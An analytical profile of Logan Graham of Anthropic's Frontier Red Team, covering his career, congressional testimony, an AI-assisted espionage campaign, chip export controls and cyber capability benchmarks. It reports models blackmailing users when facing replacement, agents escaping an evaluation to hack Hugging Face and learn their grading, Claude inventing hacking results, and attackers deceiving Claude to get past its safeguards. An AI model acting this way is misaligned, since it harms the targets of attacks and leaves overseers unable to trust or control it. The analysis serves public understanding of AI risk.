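# Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: career and public statements

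## Graham's career and the team Graham leads

Logan Graham is a machine-learning researcher and former British government adviser who heads the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a red team attacks or stress-tests its own side's system to find what can go wrong. Graham's team tests Anthropic's own models in this way, looking for abilities that could threaten national security. In a television interview on 23 July, written up in Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (2026), Graham said the team asks questions such as whether a model can hack into or out of a phone or computer, whether it will steal money or lie, and whether it will try to improve itself faster than people can keep track of.

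Graham's public statements matter mainly because of his job. His team tests models before the public can use them, and the results can change how Anthropic releases a model. Graham told Fox Business that in April 2026 the company first saw a model that could attack and exploit weaknesses in a user's computer or phone. Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, giving that model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders so that they could start patching before anyone else had it. Graham also testified before Congress in December 2025. But Anthropic employs him and sells the models his team assesses, so his claims need checking against outside evidence, especially when they concern what governments should ask of Anthropic or its competitors.

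Many of the capabilities the team looks for are dual-use, meaning they can be used both to protect and to harm. The usual example is finding software flaws, which helps both an owner who wants to fix them and a thief who wants to break in. Another common term, CBRN, stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of those four areas, Graham has named only biology among his team's subjects.

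A footnote in Graham's written testimony defines "uplift" as an estimate of how much people benefit from using a model, compared with attempting the same thing without one. The testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the printed record of the December 2025 hearing. A model therefore gives little uplift by reciting a dangerous fact that a search engine turns up in a minute, but it may give a lot by correcting a beginner's mistakes, even if it never states anything secret.

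### Education and research

The fullest account of Graham's career is the curriculum vitae he filed with Congress as a witness. He took an honours degree in economics at the University of British Columbia between 2011 and 2015, then went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship and spent five years on a doctorate in engineering science in its Machine Learning Research Group. His thesis, finished in 2020, was on causality and interpretability in machine learning. Researchers in causality try to work out whether changing one thing would change another, not just whether the two occur together. Interpretability is about making a model's workings understandable to people.

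Two short industry jobs overlapped with the doctorate. From April 2019 to January 2020 Graham worked for X, Google's research lab for long-shot projects, as the first hire on a project that combined machine learning with biology. By his account he built the first software for analysing its genomic data, and a model that matched the state of the art in computational agriculture. Between July and October 2019 he was also a research scientist at Babylon Health, a digital-health company in London. There he worked on counterfactual inference, the attempt to estimate what would have happened if something had gone differently: whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered anyway, for instance. He wrote a software library for one technique of this kind, the twin network, which runs two copies of a causal model side by side, one for what did happen and one for what would have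 happened. (Uplift is a counterfactual quantity too. It sets what someone achieved with a model against what the same person would have achieved without it.)

Most of Graham's other early publications concern work and public services, covering which tasks AI might automate, computerisation in general medical practice, and equality in automated hiring. *Toward trustworthy AI development* (2020) is the early paper closest to his present job. Miles Brundage was the lead author, and Graham was one of many co-authors. The paper discusses mechanisms for supporting "verifiable claims", which are statements by AI developers that outsiders can check. It seems fair to apply the same test to Graham's later statements.

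Before 2020 the CV has no post in cybersecurity, intelligence or defence. Graham came to those subjects through government, and then through testing models.

### Downing Street, 2020 to 2022

According to the CV, Graham was a special adviser to Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, from July 2020 to July 2022. Ministers appoint special advisers as temporary civil servants to give political advice, so that the permanent civil service can stay impartial. The government has to publish their names every year, so this is the easiest part of Graham's career to check.

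The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2020* (2020) lists Graham on Johnson's staff by 15 December 2020; the July start date comes from Graham himself. He appears again, in the same pay band and on the same salary of £80,000 to £84,999, in the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2021* (2021) and *Special adviser data releases* (2022), which list the advisers in post on 30 June of each year. He therefore certainly held the job for at least eighteen months.

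The lists also give some idea of rank. By 2022 the Cabinet Office called Graham's band "Senior Special Adviser" and had a higher one, "Special Adviser Leadership", which held five of Johnson's advisers. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counted 43 Johnson advisers in all. The Cabinet Office did not state which subjects each adviser covered.

In his CV, Graham describes himself as the UK prime minister's lead adviser on artificial intelligence, £55bn of research and development funding, technology security and data policy. He writes that he "conceived of and wrote" the 2021 National AI Strategy and started a "$1bn compute review" (compute is the processing power, mostly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models). He also takes credit for establishing a $1bn science agency in the style of DARPA, the American defence research agency. This is the Advanced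 Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA. He also lists a recruitment programme for AI talent, $20m for postgraduate places in AI, a successful argument for £5bn more in research funding, and oversight of four further strategies, on defence AI, international technology, biosecurity and digital policy.

That is a lot for two years in a first government job, and some of it is probably CV phrasing for work Graham did with other people.

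According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of the December 2025 hearing, the chairman said in introducing Graham that he had contributed to national science and technology policy and to the development of the AI strategy. Contributing to the strategy is much less than conceiving and writing it. The introduction is not strong evidence even of a contribution, since committee chairs tend to work from biographies that witnesses supply. Governments issue strategies under ministers' names, so public records are unlikely to confirm or rule out that a special adviser wrote the first draft.

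Graham describes himself as lead adviser on the £55bn in one line of his CV and writes that he "oversaw" it in another. The Cabinet Office describes special advisers as people who give ministers advice and assistance. That description fits the first line much better, because it doesn't include control of a budget.

Graham uses the verb "established" for ARIA and "started" for the compute review. An adviser can champion an agency, and perhaps help get it past a reluctant Treasury, but founding one takes ministers, public money and legislation. The billion-dollar figure Graham gives for the compute review presumably refers to the spending that was at stake or that followed, since no review costs that much.

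Other people also worked on science policy. *PM to lead council setting 'strategic direction' for UK science* (Times Higher Education, 2021) reports the government's announcement that June that Johnson would chair a new National Science and Technology Council and that Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, would lead a new science and technology unit in Downing Street. Graham acknowledges the shared role in his CV, where he writes that he "co-led" science and technology policy.

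Graham's own account is therefore the only source for how large a part he played in ARIA, the compute review and the funding decisions. The staff lists neither confirm nor contradict it. To judge his later statements, it is enough to know that he spent about two years in a prime minister's office before he began testing AI models professionally, and that he and the committee chairman both say he worked on technology there.

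### The Frontier Red Team

Graham's CV lists him as head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team from November 2022. The work does seem to go back that far, as he told the House Committee on Homeland Security that his team had tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since late 2022. The team itself came later. In July 2023, when Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), it was still "building up" a research team and inviting applications. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, an undated page that cites this post, describes the work as led by an unnamed member of its technical staff, a former British official who was then setting up a team for it. The description fits Graham. It looks as though he started on the problem in late 2022 and gathered a team during 2023, and that his CV gives one start date for both.

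The 2023 post also explains how the method works. Anthropic's researchers begin by working with specialists who have decades of experience in a field to define threat models, which set out what information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be to matter. The specialists and researchers then spend a combined 100 hours or more with the model, trying to draw out its full capabilities. This includes jailbreaking it, which means prompting it in ways that get around its safeguards. They then aim to turn what the specialists have learned into automated tests that the team can run again on the next model.

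In a trial run on biology, biosecurity experts and Anthropic's staff spent more than 150 hours over six months testing one of the company's models. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that apply to the public version. The model sometimes produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert's level, though it did so infrequently in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic concluded that models might soon present national-security risks if developers did nothing about them, and that fairly simple changes in training, along with filters, made harmful answers harder to get. It kept the details private because it considered them too sensitive, so outsiders have to take the findings largely on trust. A priority for further experiments was to measure how much a model speeds up someone trying to cause harm, compared with a search engine. This is a measure of uplift,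 though Anthropic did not call it that.

By the end of 2025 the team worked in three domains, which Graham listed for the House Committee on Homeland Security as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomy. Autonomy here means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. The team mostly evaluates Claude models and occasionally those of other developers. On the team's blog, Anthropic describes Project Vend, which tested autonomy in an ordinary business by having Claude run a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. The blog also describes Project Fetch, an uplift study of how much Claude helped staff get a robot dog to perform complex tasks. For cybersecurity, the team quietly entered Claude in hacking competitions meant for people.

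The team is small for such a large remit. In December 2024, Schechner, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it had 11 people under Graham. A year later, in the CV he filed for the hearing, Graham wrote that he had built a team of 15 researchers, with dozens of outside contractors. In a 2026 job advert, Anthropic still called the team "small, focused" but gave no number. Graham was still in charge in July 2026, when Fox Business introduced him as the team's leader.

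Over those two years, the team's stated purpose has shifted from finding out what models can do towards building defenses. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, a team member's hiring post (Heaton, 2025), described the mission as finding out whether models have "critical, advanced capabilities" and helping the world prepare. The 2026 advert added "building the defenses that matter" and named a new focus for the year, self-improving and highly autonomous systems, especially those that can act on physical equipment as well as computers. Anthropic's current page for the team, *Frontier Red Team*, describes the mission as speeding up coordination on AI safety by "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them".

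On its blog, the team used to promise analysis of cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, but Anthropic's newer page lists national security in place of biosecurity. The change may mean little, since "national security" can include biology. But the four newest posts on the page all deal with software security or cryptography. One covers a service for finding flaws in open-source software, and another covers a project in which Claude proved security properties of more than 100 software libraries. Graham also told Fox Business in July that he had spent the previous six months on cyber threats.

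## Why Graham treats frontier AI as a national-security matter

Graham made his fullest case on 17 December 2025, at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees. Three weeks earlier the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) had written to invite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Graham appeared instead and mostly said "we", so the testimony is Anthropic's position as much as his own. Put together from the oral and written statements that the House Committee on Homeland Security printed, the argument runs like this:

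1. AI models now give skilled attackers real help.
2. States will seek that help.
3. Every developer's models are exposed to this kind of misuse, not just Anthropic's.
4. Whoever leads in compute will build the strongest models, and so will lead in cyber power.
5. Testing models, sharing threat intelligence (signs of attacks or misuse that let others defend themselves) and controlling chip exports are therefore security policy.

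Graham had direct evidence for the first two claims, from a spying campaign that Anthropic had disclosed the month before. He inferred the others from that campaign and from how he expected models to develop.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organisations, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The committee's letter credits the discovery to Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, not Graham's. A human operator named each target, and Claude then surveyed its systems, used third-party software to search them for weaknesses, and tried to get in and take whatever was valuable. Most attempts failed, but a handful succeeded.

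The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work and hid where they were connecting from. Anthropic caught them within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity, when an automated detector prompted a human investigation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. Seth Magaziner, a congressman from Rhode Island, asked why detection took so long and suggested that any request to look for vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. That would be hard to do well, because such requests can serve defence as well as attack.

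Graham estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If a campaign used to take 100 hours of human labour, it would now take 10 to 20, so one operator could run five to ten campaigns in the time that one used to take. The tenfold figure roughly matches Graham's other preliminary estimate, that one operator got the work of a ten-person team out of Claude.

Those multiples leave out time spent checking, and Graham conceded that there was a lot to check. Claude often invented results, reporting credentials that did not exist or break-ins that had not happened. If finding these errors takes another 10 hours per campaign, the gain falls to between 3.3 and five times. This calculation is rough because Graham's written figure is a share of tasks, which may not take equal time. He also described the remaining 10 to 20 percent as reviewing Claude's output and directing it, so he may already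 have counted some of the checking. The multiples also measure attempts, most of which failed.

He also conceded that the campaign produced no techniques new to security specialists, and that people still had to approve the important steps: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials, and deciding what data to take. The attackers therefore mainly saved labour. A state intelligence service could have hired ten more people instead, so that saving would matter more to a group that could not.

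Some of the politicians dropped these qualifications. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, spoke of attacks with "little to no human interaction". Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", though Graham's written statement describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well have been American, but Graham did not say that the United States was the main target.

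### How much outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. In its letter to Amodei, the committee cites Anthropic's own report and one newspaper article, so the letter is not an independent account. In an article on AI and threat intelligence, AI CERTs cites unnamed researchers who urge caution because there has been little independent validation.

Their caution seems right, especially about who was responsible. Graham said Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. He cited the network the attackers used to hide themselves, the overlap between their targets and the party's known targets, and their working pattern, which followed the Chinese working day, lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours are easy to fake, and several kinds of attacker might want data from the same government agencies. The network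 is probably the best evidence of the three, but outsiders can't judge it without the technical details. Anthropic did share technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers, who could test its conclusion better than the public could.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophistication had stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. This weakens any inference from the quality of an attack to a government sponsor, and Graham relied on the group's sophistication throughout the hearing. The 2025 finding had other support, so this does not overturn it.

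The broader claim that states will seek help from AI models doesn't depend on this one attribution. Royal Hansen, a security executive at rival company Google who testified beside Graham, described a similar shift. He said government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mainly for research, troubleshooting and writing, but over the past year Google had found malware that used language models while running to write new code or disguise itself. Hansen said in his spoken statement that adversaries were "deploying" such malware, though in his written statement he described them as "experimenting" with it.

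Stronger evidence came later, in Anthropic's 2026 report, which describes a suspected Russian espionage group that automated much of its work with Claude and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Microsoft had reported on one of the group's methods that July, so part of this account has outside support. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases from the same report tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, involving several kinds of misuse.

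Anthropic also found that the help was reaching attackers with fewer resources. It reported that every class of attacker it investigated had by then adopted the operating model of the 2025 campaign, including a lone activist using stolen access keys. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, the most dangerous users stood out for how well they orchestrated the models' work, rather than for their technical skill. Graham's testimony was mostly about well-resourced attackers, and on this evidence he understated how widely the problem would spread.

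Graham was right that other developers' models are also exposed, though not all equally. In 2026, Anthropic reported finding no malicious use of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of illicit copying. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, but limited access to the Mythos models may also have helped.

### Compute and export controls

Graham called compute "the single most important input" into powerful AI. He argued that the Chinese group had used an American model because export controls, by limiting Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, had kept them from building one as good. The group therefore had to work on Anthropic's systems, where Anthropic could catch it. If the controls loosened, he argued, Chinese companies might train models that matched American ones at cyber attack but lacked their safeguards.

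Chip exports to China were politically disputed at the time. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip there. When Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, asked what such chips would do for Chinese AI, Graham said that with similar amounts of compute, Chinese developers could train models that matched or exceeded the cyber capabilities of American ones. He did not mention the president's decision, and elsewhere in his testimony he praised the administration's AI policy.

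Graham's emphasis changed after the hearing. In his oral statement, he listed three things to do "immediately": testing, sharing threat intelligence and getting models to defenders. He treated compute as a separate strategic point. A congressman later asked in writing how AI safety would hold up in an era of quantum computing. Graham again offered three recommendations from his testimony, but with export controls in place of getting models to defenders. He called keeping advanced compute from authoritarian states "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

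One weakness is in Graham's reasoning. He wrote that the attackers "had to" use American systems, but also that they probably chose Claude for its coding and agentic abilities, and that many existing models could soon run such an attack. Choosing Claude because it was the best tool doesn't mean they had no alternative. If other models were nearly good enough, the controls had achieved less than he claimed.

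Measurements from 2026 also suggest that the American lead in cyber ability is short. They concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai released the model in June 2026. It matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability, but a more recent one, from February 2026, in cyber ability, the area Graham cared about most.

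Its successor, GLM-5.3, complicates the argument further. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's first long run on huge amounts of text. Cyber ability grew faster than Z.ai expected, and the model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Compute still matters, because post-training uses it too. But a developer can apparently make a large jump in cyber ability without training a new base model, and controls meant to stop the biggest training runs might not prevent that.

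Developers short of chips can also copy stronger models, which chip controls do not directly prevent. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains some of its ability without all the work that produced it. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, and The Next Web names Moonshot and DeepSeek among them.

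Some people in the industry still think chips will hold China back. Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). The measurements fit a weaker version of Graham's premise, in which less compute keeps Chinese developers some months behind. That delay may be valuable if defenders use it well, but it is much less than the lasting lead that Graham's language suggests.

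Another objection is that Anthropic benefits commercially from the policies Graham recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, so keeping chips from them helps its business as well as American security. Graham also told Congress that CAISI's testing lets Anthropic launch its commercial models faster. But the other side also has money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes a related dispute, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models and Amodei urges caution, and notes the substantial commercial interests involved.

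Graham's best defence is that people without Anthropic's stake agreed with him. Thanedar attacked the chip sale before Graham spoke. Another witness, Michael Coates, whose firm invests only in cybersecurity, told Magaziner that once China had the same capabilities, American companies would lose the ability to impose safeguards. Anthropic's stake doesn't make the claim about compute false, and the evidence from 2026 is a more serious problem for the claim.

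### Would attacks by foreign models go unseen?

Without chip controls, Graham wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Anthropic had caught the 2025 group through the group's accounts, but an attacker who runs a model on private machines has no account for a developer to watch or ban.

The test came in August 2026, perhaps sooner than Graham expected, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai defended the release by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce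 once people can download a model and change it.

Anthropic published its own analysis that September, under the Frontier Red Team's name. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete cyber exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

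This confirms part of Graham's warning. A Chinese company produced a model with strong offensive abilities and weak safeguards, and people can use it without a developer monitoring them. Joshua Saxe had already argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run models were the greater danger because attackers could use them at many stages of an operation.

But it happened about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, while American chip controls were still partly in place. Supporters of the controls can answer that Washington had begun to loosen them in December 2025, which Graham warned against. Without knowing which chips Z.ai used, nobody can say whether GLM-5.3 shows that the controls failed or that the government relaxed them too soon.

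Graham's sentence also conflates GLM-5.3's Chinese origin with its public weights. Attackers can hide their use of the model because its weights are public. They could do the same with an American open-weight model, which chip controls would not affect. Even if the developer can't see an attack, the victim can still notice an intruder on its own network, and security companies can still study the malicious software, as Google did. Defenders would lose one early source of warning, which is serious but less than Graham claimed.

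So far the damage seems smaller than the strongest warnings implied. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert argued that there was little public sign of harm. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, still largely stood by that argument but was "nervous about it". He pointed to an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, though a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, is more worried than Lambert. He wrote that there had been no major damage because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, and he did not expect that luck to last.

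### Models that act on their own

In December 2025 Graham described models as tools that hostile people might misuse. By the following July he was also warning that the models themselves might act against their users. In the television interview that Fox Business wrote up, Maria Bartiromo asked him about an experiment in which models facing replacement accessed systems without permission and blackmailed or threatened the user. Graham called the experiment a good indicator of capabilities that were "just now becoming real", and said models were already doing "weird things sometimes" in real companies. He added that people might need to be as careful with AI as they are with other people.

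A model acting on its own has no foreign sponsor, so chip controls and attribution are of little use against it. Testing before release therefore matters more, and the danger could come from an American company's own laboratory.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had already got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

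Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes such incidents to faulty test environments built by the laboratories, rather than to models outsmarting their developers, and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. This probably explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they used the opening to attack another company, which is the behavior that supports Graham's argument. Still, both readings support better containment, and Thallam's suggestion that Congress could require companies to report such incidents would fit Graham's argument reasonably well.

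### Export restrictions on Anthropic's own models

The US government also treated frontier AI as a security matter, but in a way Graham had not asked for. According to a headline in Fox Business's account of the July interview, the Trump administration had restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the restrictions after the company worked with the government. In the interview, Graham talked about co-operation and praised Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, for helping industry decide which software flaws to fix first.

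Graham had asked Congress to control chips and the equipment for making them, and similar reasoning could justify controlling models. If a frontier model gives a country cyber power, a government can reasonably treat the model as a strategic good, just as it treats the chips that trained it. The episode also counts a little against the charge that Anthropic's security talk is purely self-serving, since this time the restrictions applied to its own products.

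They also conflicted with another part of his testimony. He had called it "an enormous strategic advantage" that Chinese operators had to use American systems, where Anthropic could detect them. Keeping foreign users off American models gives up some of that advantage and may shut out foreign defenders too. About a month after the interview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, giving foreign attackers a capable alternative that the United States could not withdraw through export rules.

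## How fast Graham says cyber and biological capabilities are rising

In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said that AI models were improving fast at hacking. He wrote that they failed most basic cybersecurity tasks in 2023, began to do them reliably in 2024, and began to beat people in some head-to-head competitions in 2025. He called the trend "very consistent".

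### From school contests to company networks

Graham's team had published scores that fit this account. Most of them come from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into deliberately flawed software to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that in less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of problems written for high-school students to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a set taken from professional contests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, up from about 5 percent for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Models can do well on public problems because they saw the answers in training, so the team also wrote new ones, and it was confident that the improvement was real.

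The word "basic" matters in Graham's account, because a model that solved nearly every school problem still failed about two in three of the professional ones. Britain's AISI, which has run its own cyber tests since 2023, gives a similar history. Its April 2026 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and that none completed an expert-level task before April 2025. If so, the reliability that Graham dates to 2024 probably arrived late that year.

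Graham's claim about 2025 is accurate, but it is easy to read too much into it. Anthropic found that Claude often placed in the top quarter in contests designed mainly for people, but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

A contest problem also tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to explore a network, break into one machine and use it to reach the next. To test these skills together, the team worked with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 machines. In March 2025 Claude could not successfully attack one by itself. When the researchers gave it Incalmo, a toolkit for such attacks that a team member had helped build, Claude followed simple instructions and carried out an attack close to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Anthropic expected that better models might soon make such toolkits unnecessary.

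### Claude Mythos Preview

The next large step came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," Graham told Bloomberg, a remark Tangermann repeats in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*.

Outside tests soon supported him. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level contest problems, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

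The network was an easy target, though, because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The model also got stuck on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version completed that one too.

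Some people still suspected hype. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf". Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and fits a straight line to the results since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits (working attacks on known flaws). Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of this trend, which would have reached the same level around November. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from three to thirteen months, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one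 to five months.

Part of the dispute arose because testers had used two different versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave to defenders was much stronger. The difference didn't show on several of the older benchmarks because both models already scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the count of serious vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence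 that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

The evidence supports Graham's "different" well for exploitation and less clearly for discovery. The model could still be dangerous, because its skill at exploitation also lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. This saves human reviewers a lot of time and would save attackers the same time.

### Whether progress is speeding up

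In July 2026 Graham reportedly went further and said that progress might be accelerating. AISI's measurements of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves give this some support. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend, and it describes its set of tasks as narrow.

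The case is weaker for general ability. Anthropic scored its own models on a version of Epoch AI's broader index and found steady growth until Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of those scores, finds that growth is 1.9 times as fast if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, but the second figure rests on only two months. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz relays a reply from the technologist Ramez Naam that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's. Anthropic may have caught up with and passed the other companies in a single release.

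Anthropic interviewed the people involved in the research behind Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. If AI had done much of that work, each model might be expected to speed up development of the next. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, and the interviews could not cover any work that Mythos Preview itself later sped up.

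### The December 2026 tests

AISI had said in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy, and it built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no weak path for the model to find.

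The models started on a machine with access to the network but no login for it, and had to recover the stored password data of the research division's chief administrator account. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for "a lot longer".

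AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. In eight months, models went from beating a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts to beating a hardened one every time.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats about the tests. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to an attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in. The network also lacked the cloud services that most companies use. How the models would fare against an alert security team is therefore still unknown, as it was when AISI tested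 Mythos Preview.

Tests on real products also show a limit. In September the security company Irregular set GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber risk by either building working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability, but Irregular's results suggest that the first is less complete.

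### Two forecasts

According to second-hand accounts, Graham predicted when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that other developers would match it within 6 to 18 months. Counting from 7 April 2026, that means between October 2026 and October 2027. Without his exact words, "match" could mean matching a test score, a released product or the full range of the model's skills.

On the loosest reading, the forecast failed within a month. AISI found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos, and Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to complete AISI's company-network simulation. But if Epoch AI is right, GPT-5.5 had matched only the early version of Mythos.

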